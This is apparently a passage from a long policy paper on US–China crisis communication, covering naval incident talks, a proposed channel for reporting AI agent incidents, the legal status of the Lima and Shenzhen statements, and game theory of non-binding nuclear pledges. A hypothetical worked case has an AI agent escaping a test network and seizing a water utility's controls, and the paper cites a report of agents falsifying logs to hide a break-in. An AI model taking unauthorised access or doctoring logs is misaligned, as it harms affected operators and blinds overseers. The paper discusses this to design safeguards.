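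At Woodside in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore military communications. The maritime meetings resumed in April 2024 and have been held twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The latest was in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, overlapping with the Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen. Officers reviewed how both sides had followed the 2014 rules during 2026, and a separate group on crisis communication had met in Washington two weeks earlier (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)). These are good signs, but the meetings have resumed before, and another War on the Rocks article describes a general pattern in which China suspends contacts during a crisis and negotiates new ones afterwards.

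### Why the results differ

Redden and Saunders give three main reasons why Moscow accepted rules at sea. Both governments feared that a collision could escalate, possibly to nuclear war. Each had surveillance ships and aircraft operating near the other's forces, so both were vulnerable to harassment. And relations were improving. Soviet admirals also privately worried that their inexperienced young captains would make mistakes far from home.

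American ships and planes regularly gathered intelligence near China's coast, and when Redden and Saunders wrote in 2012, China did much less of this near the United States. Beijing considers such operations illegitimate within its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from shore. Washington and most other governments treat those waters as open to foreign militaries. China wanted to discourage American surveillance, and rules that make close encounters safer also make that surveillance safer. A Chinese officer quoted by Redden and Saunders told Americans that his side valued the safety of its personnel but put national security first. Risky flying could help discourage surveillance, since Chinese leaders thought the United States would worry more than China about losing crews.

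The two navies' behaviour elsewhere supports this explanation. In the Gulf of Aden, where both were fighting piracy and no coastline was in dispute, they followed much the same rules and dealt with each other professionally.

Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer, opposed copying the 1972 agreement for China partly because an agreement between navies would not have covered the main offenders. In 2009, for example, two Chinese cargo ships directed by government vessels tried to snag the towed cable of the USNS Impeccable. He also thought an agreement would give the Chinese navy undeserved prestige, but this argument has weakened as that navy has grown.

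Regular use mattered too, although it was partly a result of shared interests. The Soviet and American navies had reviewed incidents every year for most of a decade before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so officers knew one another and had something to lose by cancelling the meetings. Beijing could use its meetings with the Pentagon as leverage because Washington seemed to want them more. Redden and Saunders thought China's calculations might change over 10 to 15 years as its navy grew. Fourteen years later, the Chinese navy's report on safety talks still included a complaint about "close-in reconnaissance", according to Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026).

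### What an AI incident channel would need

A government can warn another about an AI incident only if it knows about the incident, and private companies run most of the systems concerned. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said both countries would need to make major AI companies report serious incidents to their own governments. The duty to report should fall on whoever runs the agent. When investigators detected agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app, Tencent said the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models. Under a rule that didn't say who must report, Tencent and the models' developers could each have left the report to the other.

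The governments then need a threshold for reporting. Triolo suggested that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources could trigger a report. That would catch problems early but could produce so many reports that officials stopped reading them. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutting down, but a warning at that point might come too late. An intermediate rule would require a report when an agent gains control of a machine in an agreed sector, such as power, water, health or finance, whether or not it has done damage. The 1971 agreement similarly covered events that could create a risk of war, even if they had not yet caused harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that news of incidents involving nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

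The events of 2001 suggest that messages should go to an office staffed at all hours, including Sundays, with the authority to contact the military and the owners of the affected network. Naming an office would be better than naming a person of a certain rank. In 2021, US–China military talks stalled partly over whether Austin had asked to meet the right Chinese official, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). The staff need technical training. Messages should be in writing, as on the 1963 hotline, because a minister can refuse a telephone call. An automatic acknowledgement would prevent uncertainty like that over the EP-3's distress call.

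A deadline of about six hours seems reasonable for a first report, with corrections allowed later. The six hours have to start when a company or agency learns of the incident. This favours companies that don't look hard for incidents, so the domestic rules would also have to require monitoring.

An incident report must be useful without giving away secrets. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A first message could give the affected network addresses, the start time, whether the agent is still active and what its operator is doing to stop it, without describing the model. Deciding whether to share the method of entry is harder, because the victim wants it to close the hole, but the sender may not want to reveal a technique that would work on other networks. Giving precise addresses and times instead is a fair compromise, since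 the victim's engineers can then search their own records. The receiving government should be able to acknowledge a message without confirming what the agent reached.

Finally, the two governments should agree that a report is neither an apology nor an admission of legal fault. That would let them warn each other first and argue about blame later. The same clause could state that reporting an intrusion does not excuse it, which might ease any Chinese suspicion that rules for accidental intrusions would give American hackers an excuse.

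### A worked case

Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent on a mock network one Saturday. The two governments have adopted the rules above and added a right to send queries, which the other side must acknowledge within an hour.

| Beijing time | What happens | What goes through the channel |
|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | A faulty setting lets the agent onto the internet, and it takes over a control computer at an American water utility | Nothing, because nobody knows |
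| 05:00 | Utility staff notice strange commands to their pumps and trace them to China | Nothing yet |
| 06:00 | American officials can't tell whether this is an attack | Washington sends the addresses and times and asks whether Beijing knows the cause |
| 06:30 | The Chinese duty officer starts contacting companies | Beijing acknowledges the query |
| 08:00 | The company finds the agent, shuts it down and reports it | Nothing yet |
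| 09:00 | Chinese officials check the company's report | Beijing gives the start and stop times and lists two other American networks the agent entered |
| 10:00 | American engineers confirm that the commands stopped at 08:00 | Washington acknowledges the report and asks the company to keep its records |

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked how either government could assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The matching stop time would show that someone in China could turn the agent off, but a spy agency could do that too. Disclosing the two extra networks is better evidence of an accident, because spies would be reluctant to reveal access that the Americans had not discovered, though an agency might reveal its access to minor targets to protect a major one. The exchange gives Washington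 a reason to wait before retaliating, but it can't prove that the intrusion was an accident.

The company's report at 08:00 is the step most likely to fail. Chan said in Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) that Chinese labs are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". The company might also be mistaken about what happened. OpenAI's agents falsified logs to try to hide their break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, according to the Reuters account that VOA cites. If the company kept quiet, Beijing might tell Washington in good faith that no Chinese test was involved. Once American investigators traced the agent to the company, they would probably conclude that Beijing had lied, and the channel would have made the crisis worse. Beijing's first answer should therefore list which companies it has asked and which have replied, and Beijing should not deny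 involvement until it has checked their records.

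## How far such statements bind in law and in politics

A title such as "memorandum" doesn't settle whether a text is binding, so lawyers start from Article 2 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. That article defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whether it is set out in one document or in several related ones. China has joined the convention. The United States signed it in 1970 and never ratified it, but accepts much of it as customary law.

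Under this definition, two parallel readouts could in principle form a single treaty. Most political commitments don't qualify because they are not "governed by international law", which courts take to require an intention to create legal rights and duties. Leaders rarely state that intention in a press release, so judges have to infer it.

### Informal texts in court

In May 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey issued a joint communiqué in Brussels. It recorded their decision that the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, should resolve their dispute over the Aegean seabed. Greece sued alone the next year, relying partly on the communiqué (International Court of Justice, 1978). The judges knew of no rule that stops a joint communiqué from being a binding agreement, so they examined its terms and the circumstances. Nobody had signed or initialled it, and the two leaders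 had given it straight to the press. Earlier exchanges also showed that Turkey expected the two governments to negotiate the terms of a case and then go to court together. In *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf Case (Jurisdiction of the Court)* (1978), the Court found by 12 votes to 2 that it had no jurisdiction.

In 1994, the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting could bind a state. Bahrain's foreign minister had signed the minutes in Doha with his Qatari and Saudi counterparts, and Qatar relied on them to bring a territorial dispute to the Court. Bahrain objected that its minister had never intended to conclude a binding agreement. According to the Court's summary of the case, the judges found that the minutes created legal obligations because they listed commitments both governments had accepted, and saw no need to consider what the minister had privately intended.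 According to a United Nations summary, the Court also counted letters that the Saudi king had exchanged with the rulers of Qatar and Bahrain in 1987 as international agreements.

The relevant intention is therefore the one a reader can infer from the text and its setting. A minister who signs a list of promises can't escape them later by saying he thought they were only political.

In the South China Sea case, China took the opposite position and argued that a joint declaration was legally binding. It had signed the declaration in 2002 with the ten members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, and all of them undertook to settle their disputes through consultations and negotiations. When the Philippines started an arbitration in 2013, China refused to take part but argued in a position paper that this commitment ruled arbitration out. The tribunal disagreed in October 2015,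 partly because Chinese officials had themselves called the declaration a political document. It also found that several joint statements by China and the Philippines were not binding. Some of them contained the word "agree", but the surrounding language was "political and aspirational". Mathias Forteau, who leads the International Law Commission's work on non-binding agreements, concluded from this in a 2025 United Nations report that no single word determines whether a text is binding.

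The Commission's drafters have since taken a similar view. Under their 2026 text, as Fife presented it, lawyers should assess all the elements together, case by case. Members also thought the governments' later conduct was important. An explicit statement that a text is not binding would "normally" settle the matter, but the White House and Chinese readouts from Lima contain no such statement about the nuclear sentence. Some members opposed drawing any inference from the absence of such a statement.

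### Promises by one government

A state can also bind itself by a statement it makes alone. Australia and New Zealand sued France in 1973 over its nuclear tests in the atmosphere above the South Pacific. During 1974 the French president and his ministers said in press conferences, a UN speech and a television interview that the tests then under way would be the last atmospheric ones. The Court ruled in December that these public statements bound France, even though France had received nothing in return. It then ended the cases because there was nothing left to decide.

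The International Law Commission drew on this judgment and others to write ten guiding principles in 2006. Under these principles, a public declaration binds a state if the state shows that it means to be bound. Presidents, heads of government and foreign ministers can always make such a declaration, while other officials can do so only within their areas of authority. The terms must be clear and specific, judges should read any doubtful terms narrowly, and the state can't revoke the promise arbitrarily.

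The main obstacle to this route is a 1986 judgment about the border between Burkina Faso and Mali. Mali's president had told a journalist that his country would accept the findings of a mediation commission. The judges refused to treat the remark as binding, reasoning that the two neighbours could have signed an agreement if they had wanted one. France did not have that option in 1974 because it was addressing the whole world.

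### Lima and Shenzhen under these tests

| Question | Lima statement | Shenzhen understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a written text? | Yes, in parallel readouts | None is known for the military promise |
| Have both governments confirmed it? | Yes | No, only American officials have described it |
| Did anyone sign it? | No signature is known | No signature is known |
| Whose promise is on record? | Both presidents' | The presidents', as the US treasury secretary recounted it |
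| What does the wording require? | Leaders "affirmed the need" for human control | It depends on which of his phrases one uses |
| Legal status | Almost certainly not binding | Very probably not binding |

The White House wording, that the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control", describes a shared opinion and doesn't specify what either state will do. The presidents had the authority to bind their countries, and Jake Sullivan told reporters in Lima that they had "agreed" on the point, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). But the tribunal in the South China Sea case found that statements using the same word were not binding, and the Lima text resembles the Brussels communiqué much more than the Doha minutes.

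A lawyer could argue that Xi's half of the statement is a binding unilateral promise by China, because it was public and came from a head of state. The argument would probably fail because the wording is vague and because Biden and Xi could have signed an agreement when they met.

Nobody has produced a text of the Shenzhen understanding, which adds a further difficulty. Oral agreements fall outside the Vienna Convention but can still bind under customary law. In 1933 an earlier world court held Norway to an oral assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat in 1919. But the minister had written down his answer, so there was little doubt about what he had said. Judges considering Shenzhen would have to choose among Scott Bessent's different accounts, none of which appears in China's readout. Trump's own description suggests that the two sides still had work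 to do. He told Fox News that he and Xi were "going to work together on reasonable regulations", as Frudd reported in *Bessent* (2026). Unlike Norway's foreign minister, Bessent runs the Treasury and was recounting a promise rather than making one.

This conclusion is slightly less certain than the one about Lima, but only because so much about the Shenzhen meeting is private. If officials signed detailed minutes there, the Bahrain case would become relevant.

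Even a binding promise would be hard to litigate. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and China has no such acceptance in force, so each would have to consent to a case about the Lima statement. Legal form would still matter to government lawyers, and breaking a binding promise would entitle the other side to take countermeasures. A non-binding text may also have some legal use. According to Fife, members of the Commission's drafting committee pointed out that an agreement need not be binding to serve as evidence of how states interpret an existing treaty.

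### Congress and the next president

Biden did not need a vote in Congress to affirm the Lima sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department's published explanations of its authority for non-binding instruments, covering October 2023 to July 2026, all rely on the president's constitutional power to represent the country abroad. Courts have hardly tested the limits of that power for non-binding instruments.

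Until 2022, Congress had no general right to see such texts. State Department rules excluded non-binding commitments from the reports Congress received, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)* explains. Congress then extended the Case-Zablocki Act, the 1972 law on reporting international agreements, to non-binding commitments that "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on foreign policy. The State Department reports these to Congress monthly and must later publish many of them.

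The Lima statement plausibly meets this standard. Under the State Department's regulation, officials consider whether a text matters to relations with another country, whether it interests Congress or the public, and whether it creates a new commitment for the United States. The statement is strong on the first two factors but weak on the third, because it restates American policy. A committee's senior opposition member can also bring a text under the law by requesting it in writing. In April 2025 a senator made such a request for the US arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States, and the Secretary of State later submitted the diplomatic notes.

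The exemption for texts that rest on defence or intelligence authorities could leave some military AI promises unreported, but not all of them, since the State Department has reported a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI. An oral promise at Shenzhen might go unreported for a different reason. The law requires officials to write down the substance of binding oral agreements but has no explicit equivalent for non-binding ones. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress may want to clarify this.

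Compliance with the law is uneven. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged the State Department to make its reports more timely and complete. The publisher of Lawfare, a national security website, is suing over late and missing texts, and in August a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed.

Reporting a political commitment does not stop a new president from dropping it on his first day, without telling Congress or the other country. Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. Presidents have ended treaties too, but they had to give notice. Jimmy Carter had to give a year's notice to end the defence treaty with Taiwan, and Trump had to give six months' notice before leaving the 1987 missile treaty with Russia in 2019.

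Trump is not known to have publicly revoked the Lima sentence. His administration's joint statement with Britain and France in October 2025 suggests that American policy on human control of nuclear weapons doesn't depend on that sentence.

American law separately lends the commitment modest support. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed five weeks after Lima, declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The safeguards it listed include the checks that confirm an order is genuine and the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions". The act thus covered steps after the decision that Biden and Xi had left out, but the provision is a statement of policy and carries no penalty. A 2023 bill, which Congress did not pass, would have gone further by denying federal money to any system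 that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

### China's view of its own promises

China has said less about how it classifies such texts. According to Forteau's report, it was among the states that told the General Assembly's legal committee in 2024 that the authors' intention is a fundamental test. A 1990 Chinese law requires the standing committee of the national legislature to approve the ratification of treaties and important agreements. There is no sign that the standing committee considered the Lima sentence, which fits the view that Beijing sees the sentence as political.

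China's record in disputes is less consistent. It insisted that its 2002 declaration with ASEAN was binding when that would have kept it out of arbitration. In 2017, a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the 1984 Sino-British Joint Declaration on Hong Kong, a registered treaty, as a historical document with no practical significance. China also rejected the final South China Sea award of 2016, which Hong (2026), in *South China Sea Arbitration at 10*, describes as largely favouring the Philippines. The Chinese Society of International Law answered the two awards at length in *The South China Sea Arbitration Awards* (2018), which China's foreign ministry hosts on its website.

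The United States has been just as selective. In a joint communiqué of August 1982, the Reagan administration told China it intended to gradually reduce arms sales to Taiwan. The State Department's legal adviser then told a Senate subcommittee that the communiqué created no obligations under international law. In 1992 George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. Beijing protested that this broke the communiqué, which it still cites when Washington announces a sale.

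The arms sales communiqué is the most useful US–China precedent for what happens to a political commitment over time. China has been able to quote the promise for more than forty years, and American officials have kept selling arms but have had to explain why the sales are consistent with it. A promise can evidently remain useful as a basis for complaint long after it has stopped restraining anyone.

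Xi is better placed than Biden was to make a lasting promise of this kind, because he has led China since 2012 and faces no election. But China has no opposition party or independent legislature that could hold him to it.

### Why a government might keep its word anyway

A government that breaks its promises may find that others ask for more in return for the next one. This concern for reputation deters breaches best when they are visible. Unlike the F-16s, an American decision to let software authorise a nuclear launch would be invisible to China. Leaders might still fear a defector or a leaked document, so the expected harm to their reputation from a secret breach is low but not zero.

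Reciprocity is also weak for nuclear use. If Washington discovered that Beijing had automated its launch decisions, it would be unlikely to want to automate its own in response, since that would make an accidental war even more likely. The threat to respond in kind has more force in conventional war, where autonomous drones are useful and each side might drop its restraint to keep up. For the same reason, suspicion alone could undo the Shenzhen understanding, since an admiral who believes that Chinese drones already attack without human approval has a reason to ask for the same freedom.

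Voters may punish a leader who goes back on his word. Michael Tomz tested this in a 2007 study, *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, by telling 1,127 American adults about one country invading another. Some read that the US president had stayed out of the conflict. Others read that he had threatened to send troops and then stayed out. Disapproval was 33% in the first group and 49% in the second, even though the US stayed out in both cases. A threat of war is far more memorable than a sentence in a readout, so the effect for the Lima statement is probably much smaller. Dustin Tingley and Tomz later studied emissions pledges under the Paris climate agreement, which are closer to a political commitment. In their survey experiments, criticism from foreign governments made Americans more willing to support compliance.

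These experiments measure what people say about an invented situation, and in Tomz's, respondents were told that the promise had been broken. Few Americans have heard of the Lima sentence. China's public would hear of a breach only if the authorities allowed it or foreign reports got past the censors.

Bureaucratic routine may matter more than any of this. Officers follow directives, training manuals and procurement rules, and a readout affects them only if someone writes it into those documents. In October 2024, three weeks before Lima, the Biden administration turned the "in the loop" promise of its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review into a prohibition in a framework for national security agencies. An official who wants to change such a rule must draft a replacement and persuade colleagues to approve it, which takes time and creates a record. Officials in Beijing would have to do the same work.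 If the People's Liberation Army has an equivalent order, it is secret.

### How often governments keep non-binding promises

The best data on whether governments keep non-binding promises come from summits of the large industrial democracies, because their leaders have been issuing such communiqués since 1975. In *Economic Summit Declarations, 1975–1989*, George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels (1992) picked out 209 economic promises specific enough to measure and compared them with what happened. The average score was about 0.31, where 1 meant full delivery. Governments did much better on trade and energy than on interest rates.

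A research group at the University of Toronto has scored later summits and found average compliance of around three-quarters. Much of the gap between the two findings is probably due to method. Von Furstenberg and Daniels largely measured results such as growth and inflation, which governments influence but don't control. The Toronto group checks whether a government took steps towards its promise, which is a much easier standard to meet.

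Neither figure applies neatly to nuclear command. In Lima, the two governments promised to abstain from something that is completely within their control, so compliance should be higher than for a growth target. But a high compliance rate would not show that the promise caused the restraint, and no outsider can calculate a rate for Lima at all. The summit studies also didn't compare summit promises with similar legally binding ones, so they can't show whether making the promises binding would have helped.

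Environmental agreements come closer to such a comparison. In 1987 ministers from the countries around the North Sea pledged, in a non-binding declaration, to halve the nutrients flowing into its polluted areas by 1995. Older binding conventions had achieved little. Most countries roughly met the target for phosphorus but missed the one for nitrogen, which comes largely from farms and is harder to cut. In a 1998 volume of case studies on environmental commitments, editors David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff concluded that non-binding pledges often worked better than binding ones when governments were unsure how much they could deliver. Ministers could set an ambitious goal because missing it would not break the law.

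That success depended on published data and on ministers who had to face each other again at the next conference. The Lima statement has neither, whereas the 2015 cyber pledge at least had regular talks.

### The case for speed and the case for permanence

Charles Lipson's *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) gives the classic explanation of why governments choose informal agreements. They are quick to make, avoid ratification, attract less attention and are easy to change. One of Lipson's cases is the settlement of the Cuban Missile Crisis, which no treaty could have achieved because Kennedy and Khrushchev had days to agree and part of the bargain was secret. But Lipson also thought that informality has a drawback, since a government that wants to show it is serious will put its reputation behind a formal and visible promise.

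Raustiala argued in 2005 that an agreement should be assessed by its legal form, how much it demands and whether anyone monitors it. He reasoned that a government may accept demanding terms only if they are non-binding, or binding terms only if they demand little, so a treaty is not always the stronger instrument. That argument gives no reason to consider the Lima statement strong, because the statement is non-binding, demands little and is not monitored.

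Duncan Hollis and Joshua Newcomer (2009) argued that if political commitments can shape policy nearly as much as treaties do, the president should not have unlimited freedom to make them, and Congress should have some part in the process. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway reached a related view from their much larger collection of texts and pressed mainly for more disclosure. Supporters and critics of informal agreements disagree less than they seem to, because supporters are mostly concerned with reaching an agreement, while critics are concerned with who approved it and what happens after the next election.

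Speed is a weak argument for informality in the case of the Lima sentence. By Sullivan's account, officials needed more than a year to negotiate it. American and Russian diplomats took about a year to negotiate New START, with its limits and inspections, although they could build on decades of earlier treaties. The Senate took another eight months to approve that treaty. Informality helped the Lima sentence mainly by avoiding the need for approval, which the Senate might well have refused in 2024 for any agreement with China.

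The statement also lacks a notice provision, which would have been easy to include. A treaty would probably have required a president who wanted to withdraw to notify the other government, which would then have known that its assumptions were out of date. Biden and Xi could have promised in a non-binding text to inform each other before changing their policies on human control.

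## Whether restating existing policy has real value

There is no sign that the United States or China has broken the Lima statement. A sceptic would reply that there is also no sign that either ever wanted a computer to decide on nuclear use, so they give up nothing by keeping the promise, and their compliance proves nothing.

### Easy promises are easy to keep

In the early 1990s, scholars including Abram and Antonia Chayes noticed that states keep most of their international agreements even though hardly anyone punishes a breach. They concluded that most breaches come from ambiguous wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and that governments should respond with consultation and help rather than sanctions.

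Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, objected that governments choose which agreements to make. They imagined a school board member who finds that the orchestras in her district make as few mistakes as those elsewhere, despite a 75% cut in rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched from Mahler to easier music by Haydn. She can't tell what the cuts did unless she allows for the difficulty of the music. Likewise, governments may comply with most of their agreements because they only promise what they can easily deliver.

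They measure an agreement's difficulty by its depth, which they estimate by comparing the terms with what a state was doing when it signed, or with the way its conduct was already changing. Some famous arms agreements look shallow on this measure. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. The second, in 1979, left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. START I was deeper, since it cut warheads by about 40%, but the Soviet Union was collapsing and nobody can say what it would have built without the treaty.

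Downs and colleagues argue that deeper promises need stronger enforcement, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation. In their example, two countries each charge a 100% tariff. A deal to cut tariffs by 5% would hold if each country responded to cheating by raising its tariff again for two periods, but even a threat to retaliate forever would support a cut of only about 37%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which Downs and colleagues describe as ambitious and badly kept, fits this pattern. Japan's cruiser Atago was 20% larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers weighed close to 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000.

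The Lima statement requires so little today that it needs no enforcement. It would require more if a government came to see an advantage in automatic launch, for example because faster missiles left a president only two minutes to decide. The promise would then start to matter, but there would be no mechanism to enforce it.

Downs and colleagues object to treating a good record on easy promises as evidence that governments would keep hard ones without enforcement, not to shallow agreements as such. They concede that their argument fails if governments are rarely tempted to cheat, which may well be true of a promise that humans will make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

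### Talk that costs nothing

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) examines whether promises and other messages should change a listener's mind when they are non-binding, impossible to verify and have no direct effect on the sender's payoff. In one example, an employer has a demanding job and an easy one to fill and doesn't know how able a worker is. If able workers enjoy the demanding job and less able ones would hate it, the employer can find out by asking. But if everyone wants the demanding job because it pays better, everyone claims to be able and the employer learns nothing.

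A pledge of human control looks more like the case in which every applicant, qualified or not, wants the same job. A government that secretly planned to automate its nuclear launches would also want its rival to believe that humans controlled them. If governments would sign whatever their plans, a signature carries no information about those plans.

The long negotiation suggests that China gave something up by agreeing to the statement, perhaps some closeness with Russia, as Sullivan claims. But a sacrifice makes a promise more believable only if it deters insincere governments more than sincere ones. Annoying Russia would have hurt China equally whether or not it planned to automate decisions to use nuclear weapons. China's agreement could still be informative if it had more to gain from reassuring the United States when it had no such plans, which is possible but hard to show.

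*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026) reaches a related result with a mathematical model of two groups that suspect each other. In the model, reassurance reduces conflict only when it requires a moderate sacrifice. If the sacrifice is too small, hostile groups offer the same reassurance, and if it is too large, peaceful groups don't offer any.

Farrell and Rabin also reject the view that cheap talk is always worthless. A worker who is tempted to exaggerate slightly can't credibly state her exact ability, but she can credibly say whether it is high or low, because a false claim of high ability would land her in a job she couldn't handle. The further the two sides' interests diverge, the vaguer a believable message has to be. This is a charitable explanation of diplomatic vagueness, but it doesn't fit the Lima statement very well. "Human control" is vague in a less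 useful way, because each government can give the phrase its own meaning.

### A worked example

Suppose two rival governments must each decide whether to keep nuclear launch decisions with people (restraint) or hand them to machines (delegation). The numbers are invented ratings of how good each outcome is for one government, and the other faces the same choice.

| | Rival is restrained | Rival delegates |
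|---|---|---|
| This government is restrained | 4 | 0 |
| This government delegates | 3 | 3 |

Restraint is worth 4 if the rival is also restrained and 0 if it isn't, while delegation is worth 3 either way. Restraint therefore has the higher expected value only if the government thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to be restrained. If it starts out thinking the probability is 70%, restraint has an expected value of 2.8, so the government delegates, although both sides would have preferred joint restraint.

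Now the rival signs a pledge of human control. Suppose that restrained governments sign such pledges 95% of the time and other governments sign them 60% of the time. The probability that this rival is restrained becomes

(0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.665 ÷ 0.845, or about 79%.

Restraint is now worth about 3.15, so the pledge changes the decision even though it required no sacrifice and nobody verified it. If all governments sign, the probability stays at 70% and the pledge changes nothing. With the other numbers unchanged, the pledge changes the decision only if fewer than about 74% of unrestrained governments sign.

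The effect also depends on the government's starting belief. With signing rates of 95% and 60%, a signature changes the decision only if that belief is between about 65% and 75%. A government below that range remains too suspicious to hold back, and one above it would have held back anyway. A refusal to sign would be much more informative than a signature, since it would lower the belief from 70% to about 23%.

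This example assumes that a government that delegates gets 3 whatever its rival does, so it gains nothing from a false promise. That assumption is probably too generous, because the government might prefer a restrained rival, which may respond more slowly because it waits for a human decision. If delegating against a restrained rival were worth 3.5, insincere governments would have a reason to sign, and a government would have to be about 86% confident of its rival's restraint to choose restraint itself.

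The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this problem in 1990 about the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but each can catch rabbits alone. A hunter who plans to catch rabbits still wants the other to hunt the stag, because that leaves more rabbits for him, so his promise to join the stag hunt is little evidence that he will. Farrell and Rabin took this argument seriously but suspected that talk would help anyway.

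Experiments give them some support. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested Aumann's claim and found strong coordination when players chose their message before their action. In an experiment described in *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game*, people who had scored high on trust cooperated 68% of the time with partners they knew had also scored high, but only 29% of the time with partners who had scored low. However, the experimenters supplied those scores, so players had no reason to suspect a lie, whereas a government has reason to suspect one when its rival makes a promise.

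The worked example also treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but the rival is making the same calculation. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed how this can lead to an arms race. In their model, a few governments want to arm whatever happens. Slightly less aggressive governments arm because they fear those few, which frightens the next group, until even peaceful governments arm. Under some conditions this makes an arms race certain, even though almost no government wanted one. If the governments that would arm regardless are rare enough, talk can reduce the probability of a race to nearly zero.

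Talk helps partly because some governments admit to being difficult. The most aggressive governments send the same peaceful message as ordinary ones, because they want their rival to stay unarmed, so a peaceful message doesn't prove peaceful intentions. Only moderately tough governments send a hostile message, because they care most about knowing what the rival will do and would rather provoke it than be left guessing. Neither Washington nor Beijing has made such an admission about automating nuclear launches, so the talks in Lima could do little to reveal which type of government each one was.

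No statement helps if delegation is better whatever the rival does. Suppose delegating against a restrained rival is worth 5 instead of 3. Delegation is now better whether the rival is restrained (5 against 4) or not (3 against 0), so even a government certain of its rival's restraint would delegate. The two sides would have to change the outcomes to prevent this, for example by adding inspections and penalties.

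A signature matters only in a narrow range of cases, and most real decisions may fall outside it. Almost no official in either country claims that automating the final nuclear decision would bring any advantage. If delegation were worth only 1, restraint would be the better choice whenever the rival was more than 25% likely to be restrained, and both governments probably thought the chance was higher than that before Lima. Autonomous drones are closer to the opposite case, because armies want them whatever their rivals do. On this reasoning, the Lima statement was largely unnecessary, and the Shenzhen understanding is probably too weak to restrain anyone.

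### Five ways it could still matter

A restating pledge could nevertheless have value for two governments in several ways:

- A rival could learn something about the other side's intentions.
- The belief that both sides are restrained could become mutual, so that each knows the other holds it too.
- Later leaders could find it harder to drift away from the policy.
- Officials who favour the policy could cite the pledge in arguments at home.
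- Later negotiators could start from words that both sides have already accepted.

The older agreements are the best available test of these claims, although most of them were not pure restatements.

| Case | Was the promise new? | Could others see a breach? | Pressure behind it | Follow-up | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Yes | Yes, the crews involved could | Dangerous encounters that worried both navies | Yearly reviews | Some harassment stopped after complaints |
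| Sentence on nuclear war, from 1985 | Hardly, after its first use | Only if nuclear war began | Varied | Arms talks in some periods | Leaders kept repeating it; effect on conduct unclear |
| Detargeting, 1994 and 1998 | Yes, but quickly reversible | No | Little | No checks | Useful US–Russian technical talks; possibly safer accidents |
| US–China cyber pledge, 2015 | Not on paper; yes if US accusations were right | Partly, on victims' computers | Threat of US sanctions | Ministerial talks and a hotline | Small at most; intrusions were already falling |
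| Lima statement, 2024 | No for Washington; a first public statement for Beijing | No | None known | None | The UN General Assembly cited it |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Unclear | Rarely | None known | None announced | None known |

The record best supports the idea that agreed wording is useful later. Leaders have reused the sentence on nuclear war for four decades. The G20 adopted the principle of the cyber pledge within two months, and the UN General Assembly took note of the Lima sentence in 2025. The benefit is modest because governments can repeat words without changing what they do.

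Washington and Beijing have made surprisingly little use of the sentence they agreed on in Lima. Xi's later phrase, quoted in the title of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), was about AI in general, and Bessent spoke only of humans being "involved" in military decisions. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), a report on the Indian news site Rediff, gave both versions, but its title combined Xi's "control" with Bessent's military subject to make a promise that neither government had announced. This mistake would have been less likely if both governments had published the same sentence, as they did in Lima.

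The evidence that a rival learns something from a restatement is weaker. Americans learned in Lima that Xi was willing to say in public what China had not said before, but they could not tell whether he would have said the same while planning to automate. In other cases, the better information came from outside the pledge. Russian officers revealed more about their missiles in the technical talks before detargeting than Yeltsin did in his promise, and investigators learned about Chinese hacking from the victims' computers.

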